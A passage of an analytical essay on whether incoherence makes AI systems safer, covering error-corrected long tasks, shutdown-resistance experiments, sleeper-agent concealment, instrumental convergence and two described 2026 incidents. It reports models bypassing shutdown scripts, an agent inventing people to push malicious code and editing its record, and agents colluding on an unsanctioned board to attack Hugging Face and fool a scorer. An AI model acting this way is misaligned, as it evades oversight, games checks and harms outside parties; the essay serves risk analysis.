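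The steps cancel out only if they don't favour any direction. If 51% of them go east, the walker drifts 200 metres east on average over 10,000 steps, which is twice the typical scatter. Over a million steps, the drift is 20,000 metres and the scatter about 1,000. A system can therefore look erratic from hour to hour and still get a long way because of a tendency that hardly shows in any single action.

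Later steps must also be able to undo earlier ones, and Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the real world often can't be reversed. If there is a cliff 50 metres east of the start, the coin-tosser has about a 62% chance of reaching it within 10,000 steps. Likewise, a program that deletes and creates files at random doesn't bring back the deleted ones.

### Long chains of steps

Some kinds of harm require every action in a long series to succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failure, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000. The arithmetic is the same whether a step fails because the system has changed its aim or because it has made a mistake.

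This protection can disappear quickly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses how long a task can be if a model must complete it with probability s and gets each step right with probability p. Solving pᴴ = s for the length H gives

H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% chance of success, H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on an ordinary test, makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long.

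Error correction has an even larger effect. In the method of Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a language model answers each step several times, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99%, a whole chain succeeds as follows.

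| Lead required (k) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 2 | 99% | 90% | practically never |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Reaching a lead of four takes just over four answers per step on average. So with about four times the work, a project that would almost always fail within 1,000 steps usually gets through a million.

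Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, and made a separate series of calls for every move. Each call included the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It accepted an answer once that answer led every other by three votes. Every move was correct, although one took 18 rounds of voting.

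The surrounding program connected the calls over a million moves, and no single call pursued a goal for that long. A model that cannot pursue a goal that long by itself can therefore still be part of a system that does. But people had divided the task into steps and supplied the strategy. Voting also needs a fixed question, because if the system's goal changed from one call to the next, there would be no common right answer for the votes to settle on. This kind of error correction therefore makes up for unreliable execution much better than for unstable goals.

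Voting also fails when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. If 40% of answers are right and the other 60% agree on one wrong answer, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but voting until one answer leads by four picks the right one only about 16% of the time. *LEAD* (2026) reports this problem in Checkers Jumping, another puzzle, where a few hard moves produced systematic errors and extra votes did not help. Its method, which combines predictions that look several moves ahead, solved longer versions of the puzzle.

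Real steps differ in difficulty and one failure can affect the next, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts for real projects. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It describes a pattern in which runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. An agent that usually fails may therefore still occasionally complete a long, harmful project.

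### Resistance to people who intervene

Suppose operators make ten attempts to shut a system down and need only one to succeed. A system with a 50% chance of evading each attempt survives all ten about 0.1% of the time, while one with a 99% chance survives all ten about 90% of the time. A system without a steady aim might block an operator once, but it has no reason to do so again. This gives people time to correct the mistake, unless the damage is already done.

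Experiments show that models can block a shutdown without having any lasting goal. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes one such experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs.

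An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over everything else. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how they could shut themselves down.

Thorstad argues that these results provide little evidence about resistance in a catastrophe. The task was harmless, the evidence comes from a single study, and most of the cases of resistance involved one model. The models had also been told to finish the problems, so the shutdown script may have been just an obstacle to that task. Each run included only one shutdown to bypass. To test for sustained resistance, an experimenter would have to try a second shutdown method, and then a third, after the original task had ended.

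### Faults that people can see

Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherence to be obvious at every stage of development, so developers could deal with it before much depended on the system. This argument works well only for random faults that are frequent and occur under test conditions. If a system goes wrong at random in 1% of runs, 1,000 test runs will almost certainly reveal the fault. If it goes wrong once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 test runs will miss the fault 99% of the time.

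A steady agent with the wrong goal could pass any number of tests by behaving well whenever it thinks people are testing it. Alexander's example in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* is an AI trained to bake cakes. Because of a flaw in its training, it wants certain arrangements of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this desire 94%, but a strange crystal that no human would want satisfies it 99.9%. The AI knows that its owners would retrain it or turn it off if it started making crystals, so it has a reason to keep baking.

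He compares it to an American whose only ambition is to make the Soviet Union more powerful than the United States. This person gains nothing by calling for surrender in the town square and would probably go to prison for bombing a military base. A cleverer plan is to act like a patriot for years, get a job in the CIA or the Air Force, and wait for a chance to pass on secrets.

Few human sympathisers are steady enough to do this, because keeping such a secret means avoiding mistakes every day for a long time. Someone with a 0.1% chance of giving themselves away on any day has only about a 16% chance of lasting five years. Incoherence therefore protects people from sleeper agents as well as from open attacks. But an AI system might be much less likely to slip on any given day, and its owners might not recognise a slip when they saw one.

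Alexander notes that ordinary troubleshooting could make the problem harder to see. Developers would find and fix the flaws that leave an AI too stupid to hide its failures, but miss the ones that make it a successful sleeper agent. A system with no visible faults could then be either safe or very coherent with the wrong goal. Even if somebody caught a sleeper agent, people might treat it as a single faulty robot and keep using the others.

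### Why a lasting goal might add danger

A system has reason to resist or hide only if it gains something by doing so. The usual explanation of why it would gain is instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, resources and information are useful for most goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. More power would help it, even though its goal has nothing to do with power over people. Some systems are exceptions, such as one whose goal is to do nothing.

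Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to defend part of this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been switched off, so staying on adds options without removing any. Free information works the same way, because an agent can always ignore it. An agent that maximises expected utility will never do worse with these extra options, whatever it wants.

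But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible futures (the example is adapted from Tarsney). In one position, an agent can rule out any one future and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one future to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of a sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one terrible future prefers the first position, where it can rule that future out. An agent that wants one particular future and cares about nothing else prefers the second, where that future has a chance of a half rather than a third. We can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing its goals.

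Tarsney concludes that we often can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will do. He thinks it is more informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world of many competing powers, where seeking control is risky and uses up resources.

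In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad reviews the leading defences of instrumental convergence and finds them too weak to support the usual argument for catastrophe. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

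Alexander Turner and colleagues gave one formal defence in 2021, when they proved that keeping options open is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to states. In a simplified case, an agent can choose to stay in any one of four states, one in which it is off and three in which it is on. If each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, switching off is best only a quarter of the time.

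Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If there are 97 of these and three other states, the same reasoning implies that 97% of reward assignments favour counting sheep forever. Developers could then make agents safe simply by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states much like being off, then the number of states doesn't predict its behaviour in the original case either. He adds that training doesn't assign rewards at random, just as it isn't merely luck that a person who helps an old woman across the road doesn't prefer to rob her.

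These objections seriously weaken the attempt to derive dangerous power-seeking from almost no assumptions about an agent's goals, but they don't show that such power-seeking is unlikely in the systems people build. Thorstad supports his optimism partly by asking GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused on moral grounds, but this is weak evidence because models' stated preferences often don't guide their work.

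Incoherence can limit harm because the benefits of gathering resources come later. A system that needs a month to earn the money for a data centre must still want the data centre at the end of the month. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises scenarios of instrumental convergence for tending to assume one goal that determines everything else an agent does. A system with brief or conflicting aims has less reason to plan for its own survival and is less able to do so.

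A system whose final aims keep changing might be an exception, because money and influence help with many goals and it could keep collecting them under each new aim. Governments with opposing programmes, for example, all keep the tax office running. This is speculative, and it would not apply to a system that changes direction before it has collected anything.

### When capability outgrows incoherence

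Sohl-Dickstein multiplies a system's total capability by the fraction of it applied coherently. By this measure, a system can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. In the following invented example, capability doubles with each generation and the coherent fraction falls by a quarter.

| Generation | Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
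| 1 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| 3 | 400 | 45% | 180 | 220 |
| 4 | 800 | 34% | 270 | 530 |

Effective capability more than triples, even though by the fourth generation most of what the system does serves no common goal. Doubling total capability makes a system more effective unless the coherent fraction falls by half or more. A trend towards incoherence is therefore not enough to make successive systems safer. The incoherent remainder, counted as wasted in this product, could also cause accidents.

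The product makes most sense for work that people can divide into separate pieces. An office where a third of the staff do their jobs can still answer a lot of letters. The product is misleading for a chain in which every step has to serve the same end. Suppose the coherent fraction is also the chance that a given step serves that end, and nothing corrects a wrong step. A chain of twenty steps then succeeds about 1% of the time in the first generation and less than once in a billion times in the fourth. Growing capability would not offset the loss of coherence unless the system used some of that capability to check its work. Incoherence therefore protects much better against a harmful plan with many dependent steps than against harm that adds up piece by piece.

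### ChaosGPT

In 2023, an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. The agent was a version of Auto-GPT, which Bales and colleagues describe as software that adds internet access and other abilities to ChatGPT. The attempt failed, though not necessarily because the agent was incoherent.

Lack of skill is enough to explain the failure. A perfectly coherent agent with the same knowledge and tools would still have had no workable way to kill everyone, however long it tried. Incoherence may also have contributed, but the outcome doesn't show whether it did, because either shortcoming would have been enough to cause the failure. The user supplied the goal, so the case provides no evidence about whether models develop harmful goals of their own.

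A fairer test of ChaosGPT's coherence would have been to give the same agent a long, harmless job made up of steps it could already do. If it had lost track of the job, incoherence would have been an obstacle to any long project, including a harmful one. If it had finished, only its lack of skill would have prevented a serious attempt at its original instruction, and a more skilled agent with the same instruction would not have had that limit.

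## When incoherent systems do serious harm

ChaosGPT was too weak to carry out its instruction, so its incoherence hardly mattered. Incoherence may matter just as little when a system is far stronger than the people around it.

### The amoeba argument

Gwern made this argument in a comment on Sohl-Dickstein's essay. As Gwern reads it, the essay assumes that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and then offers evidence that more powerful agents are less coherent. Together, these claims would mean that people have little to fear from superintelligent machines. Gwern saw no need to dispute the evidence because he thought the assumption was obviously false.

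He rewrote the essay's opening with humans in place of the superintelligent machine and amoebas in place of humans. The owner of a food factory tells a human to maximise production, and the human kills amoebas with bleach and soap and covers the Earth in crops. The amoebas think this is unlikely because humans are a hot mess, even though people already kill amoebas all the time by cleaning kitchens and pouring chemicals down drains, usually without knowing it. Gwern adds that he has broken thermostats that controlled the temperature perfectly, and that the US Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind everyone.

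Sohl-Dickstein expected accidents rather than the pursuit of a misaligned goal, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Gwern attacks. The amoeba argument refutes the claim that incoherence is enough to make a much stronger system safe, but not Sohl-Dickstein's conclusion.

Amoebas have also survived beside people, and a participant in a related LessWrong discussion thought humans might survive beside an incoherent superintelligence for similar reasons. People don't hunt down every ant, because it isn't worth the energy. The participant expected human existence to be in danger mainly if people threatened the machine or came into conflict with it. The passenger pigeon, however, threatened no one and was once among the most numerous birds in North America. Hunting and forest clearing had still wiped it out by 1914, though nobody had planned its extinction.

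### How much incoherence would offset power

Gwern allows that a weaker assumption might be true, namely that incoherence makes a powerful agent less likely to do harm than its power alone would suggest. He asks how much less likely, and how fast incoherence would have to grow to cancel out growing power. Without an answer, he argues, people who rely on incoherence can claim only that it lowers the risk by some unknown amount, which may be tiny.

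In the simple case of the random walk, suppose the walker who tosses a coin is much stronger than the steady one and takes steps of 1,000 metres instead of one. After 10,000 steps, the stronger walker's typical distance from the start is 1,000 × √10,000, or 100,000 metres, ten times the steady walker's 10,000. In general, moving at random for n steps cancels a strength advantage of a factor of √n. That factor is 100 for 10,000 steps and 1,000 for a million, so these two walkers would be level after a million steps.

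Incoherence offsets greater power when harm has to build up over many steps. It protects people much less when a single action can do the damage, even if the next action goes in the opposite direction. Gwern makes a related point about insurance. Suppose each policy's cost typically varies by $1,000, independently of the others. The total cost then typically varies by $10,000 for 100 policies and by $100,000 for 10,000 policies. The variation per policy falls from $100 to $10, but the insurer's worst years become much more expensive. He expects the outliers of more powerful agents to be more destructive in the same way, even if their actions increasingly cancel out.

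Gwern also asks how anyone knows that estimates of an agent's power don't already account for its incoherence. Time horizons partly reflect incoherence, because an agent that loses track of its goal fails the task. Someone who predicts an agent's danger from its time horizon and then lowers the estimate for incoherence may be counting the same weakness twice.

He goes too far in concluding that the weaker assumption amounts to almost nothing. Incoherence can ruin a harmful plan with many dependent steps, but it gives much less protection against harm that needs only one mistake, one unusual run or a few hours of steady effort.

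### Accidents

A system in charge of something critical can do great harm by failing at random, even if it has no aim. The size of the harm depends on what the system controls and how quickly people can step in. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American financial firm, sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software had no goal of losing money, and people could switch it off, but the trades had gone through by the time they did.

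Greater capability can increase the total number of accidents, even if it makes an accident less likely in each use, because more capable systems may be used more widely. Suppose a hospital's AI system handles 10,000 doses a day and gets one in 100,000 dangerously wrong, which is about one every ten days. A better version gets one in a million dangerously wrong, so a hundred hospitals of the same size adopt it. Together they give a million doses a day, and the system now makes about one dangerous error a day.

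A pharmacist who checks each dose may catch an incoherent system's error, and the system will not resist the correction. This protection fails when the harm is irreversible or happens faster than people can react.

### Repetition

If a system has probability p of doing something harmful in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

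If a system has a 0.001 probability of committing a harmful act on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is about 10% over 100 runs, 63% over 1,000 and 99% over 5,000. Making the act ten times rarer doesn't lower the overall chance if people use the system ten times as much, because the chance over 10,000 runs is again about 63%.

If a system passes a safety test in 999 runs out of 1,000, then 99.9% of its error under pass/fail scoring is variance. The system is indeed inconsistent, but a single bad run can do serious harm when the damage is permanent. Its inconsistency would be much less of a problem if later runs could undo the harm, as with a misfiled document.

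Copies of one AI model are also less independent than the formula assumes. They have the same training and often receive the same instructions, so a situation that makes one misbehave may make many misbehave at once. For example, a company might have 1,000 agents that all misbehave if a certain event happens, and the event might have a 0.1% chance of happening each day. Misbehavior is then much less likely on a given day than if each agent independently had a 0.1% chance of misbehaving, but when it happens it involves all 1,000 agents, which is worse if they can combine their efforts.

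### Brief coherence

A system can be inconsistent between runs but purposeful within each one, just as a person who abandons every career after a month may still be able to plan a burglary and carry it out the next day. Hägele and colleagues measured only the consistency between runs.

Johnston thought that such a system would be unstable, but a language model reads its plan and the results of its earlier actions before each step, which helps keep it stable within a run. A new run may start without them. Participants in a later LessWrong discussion suggested looking for coherence in the whole process that carries out a task, even if the underlying model has no stable goals. One of them argued that tasks require coherence but minds do not. A reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay similarly imagined a superintelligence that is a mess overall but contains several threads of activity, each pursuing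 its own goal very steadily.

The danger from an incoherent system depends on how long the harm takes to carry out. Suppose each of 1,000 copies of a system picks an aim at random every morning, and one aim in 1,000 would lead it to attack a power station. If an attack takes an afternoon, the chance that at least one copy attempts it on a given day is about 63%. If it takes two days, a copy has to pick the same aim two mornings in a row, and the chance that at least one copy does so over a given pair of days is about 0.1%. The copies would almost never finish longer projects.

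That protection depends on each run starting from nothing. If one run leaves notes, tools or passwords where another can find them, the second may continue the first one's project, and the aim can then outlast any single run.

### Viruses and worms

Some things do serious harm without any intelligence. A virus particle has no plan, but an infection can make billions of copies of it. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program, now known as the Morris worm, that copied itself from one computer to another. It didn't delete files, but it kept copying itself onto machines that already had it, until many became too slow to use. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

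The worm was coherent. It did one thing over and over, so the effects of its copies added up instead of cancelling out. It therefore shows that harm doesn't require intelligence, but not that incoherence is dangerous. Its fixed behaviour also made it easier to stop, because programmers who had studied one copy knew how to protect machines against all of them. An intelligent agent is harder to defend against, even if it is less consistent, because it is much less predictable than a worm and may respond to an obstacle by trying something new.

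### The AISI incident

In July 2026, several of these routes to harm appeared in real incidents. One occurred at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that usually block dangerous activity, to measure what they could do.

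According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates come from one unusual test and don't indicate how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

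Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort to add malicious code to a public software project. The agent invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

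This is a clear example of brief coherence. The agents usually stayed within the task, but one pursued an unsanctioned plan through many steps and adjusted it when a person got in the way. That persistence is closer to sustained pursuit than to an accident. But the agent was still trying to solve the challenge it had been given, and AISI doesn't know when it understood that its actions were real. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them, so some effects of a run continued after it ended.

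Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the person making it never wanted. The term better fits an agent that pursues its assigned task by unacceptable means than one with a private goal. AISI likewise describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

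A much larger incident happened earlier that month, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR,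 and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

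Early accounts of the attack, including a late July report in Fortune (2026), said the models were searching Hugging Face's data for solutions that would help them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents already had a way to work out the flag for any task. But the agents believed the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag as intended, so they wanted to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

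The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 attackers expressed when they joined at the busiest point of the attack. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
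| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Much of their analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception in its work but were not confident they would have caught it. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, though quotations from many agents support the general finding that they were preoccupied with the scorer.

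The effort was useless by the agents' own standards. OpenAI wrote that it did nothing to improve their scores. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone. The cause was a false belief about the scorer rather than incoherence. Investigating the scorer made sense given what the agents believed about it, so even a coherent system can do a great deal of pointless damage when its beliefs are mistaken.

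### A disorganised group with a lot of power

The agents did act incoherently in other ways. OpenAI described the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" because its members got in each other's way. One agent complained that others were blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. Another announced a risky step, gave the rest about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Some raised false alarms by setting off their own experiments. One accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted.

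Even so, hundreds of agents divided up work, assigned owners to shared resources and usually respected vetoes. In the terms used for organisations, the group's relative coherence was mediocre and its absolute coherence was high. It wasted a lot of effort, but it put in so much that it still broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This supports Gwern's view that great power can make up for disorganisation, although Hugging Face was a much more equal opponent than an amoeba.

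Individual agents also drifted from their assigned goals. Each had its own task, but some took on work that could only help others, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. One agent said in its reasoning that it had moved from its original challenge to work for the "swarm". A test of goal drift would count this as a loss of coherence. In this case, the drift made the group more dangerous because the agents moved towards a shared project, so their individual deviations didn't cancel out.

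The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves had limits. One that had proposed a risky kind of experiment agreed to try a more ambitious version near the end of its own run, then backed out because it judged the risk greater than the benefit. An ethical objection also stopped one agent from emailing a real researcher to ask for access to private data, after another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely stopped anything. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

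There is little evidence about how hard the attackers would have worked to keep going if people had tried to stop them. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity had already fallen when Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Several of these noticed they had lost access and decided to wait.

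OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt an internal service at the beginning of July, and agents created a new one within days. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra said that OpenAI's report described agents based on a different model finding the new board on July 19 and building on the work there. The larger pattern persisted without any agent having to survive from one episode to the next, because new agents met similar problems, had similar tendencies and could read what others had left.

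### A training accident

On one reading, the attack happened because OpenAI unintentionally trained its agents into habits that were dangerous in combination. OpenAI names four that contributed: cheating to obtain higher scores, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of the system. The company says that training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the July tests.

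Unauthorised communication also became more common during a training run. OpenAI had trained some agents to work together using an approved tool, and it believes that agents without the tool generalised from this. On 12 May, almost two months before the attack, an agent that needed a file left the first message on an improvised board, asking whether anyone had found it.

The tasks fit this explanation too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that had learned never to give up and could not solve a task legitimately was likely to look for other ways to get a passing score. The agents also showed little interest in people. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automatic checks. This is somewhat reassuring, because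 a system secretly planning against its developers would have had more reason to think about those developers.

### Competent pursuit of a goal nobody set

The other reading is that the agents competently pursued a goal nobody had given them. They were instructed to use one particular weakness, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task but continued anyway. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting humans, and none where an agent did so.

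Habit alone is also a poor explanation of how the agents planned. They formed theories about the scorer, designed experiments to test them and changed approach when the results were poor. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that training may have rewarded some of the separate behaviours but could not have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face in training. She compared this to people, who have evolved instincts but can also use a general planning ability to pursue goals that evolution did not select for, such as becoming a senator.

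Cotra found the length of the projects especially worrying. About a year earlier, agents typically cheated by editing the tests for a piece of software, which took minutes. The July projects ran for days, and some would have taken longer to finish. The agents also gathered access and tools in case they became useful later, often without a specific use in mind. This resembles instrumental convergence, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and their behavior doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake.

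The two readings are compatible, because one explains where the behaviour came from and the other describes what it was like. A goal that the developer didn't intend can still guide a system's plans. Soares predicted roughly this about aims picked up in training, but the goal in this case was narrower than in his examples. Passing a test is close to the assigned task, and there is no evidence that individual agents had any goal that would outlast the testing.

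If specific habits caused most of the trouble, OpenAI could prevent much of it by no longer rewarding them and by giving agents an acceptable way to abandon impossible tasks. But if training has produced a general tendency to seek high scores by any available means, removing known habits may only lead agents to look for other means. The AISI incident gives some support to the second possibility. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that their task had no legitimate solution, but others misbehaved even when they had the instructions to solve it as intended.

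According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforce misbehaviour of this kind and whether a developer's planned remedies would work. Wijk and colleagues could not examine this for the July attack because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effects of training. Cotra suggested repeating the tests with other kinds of impossible task, to see whether the subject of cybersecurity had contributed. Nobody can currently run those tests on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has withdrawn it from use, including by its own researchers.
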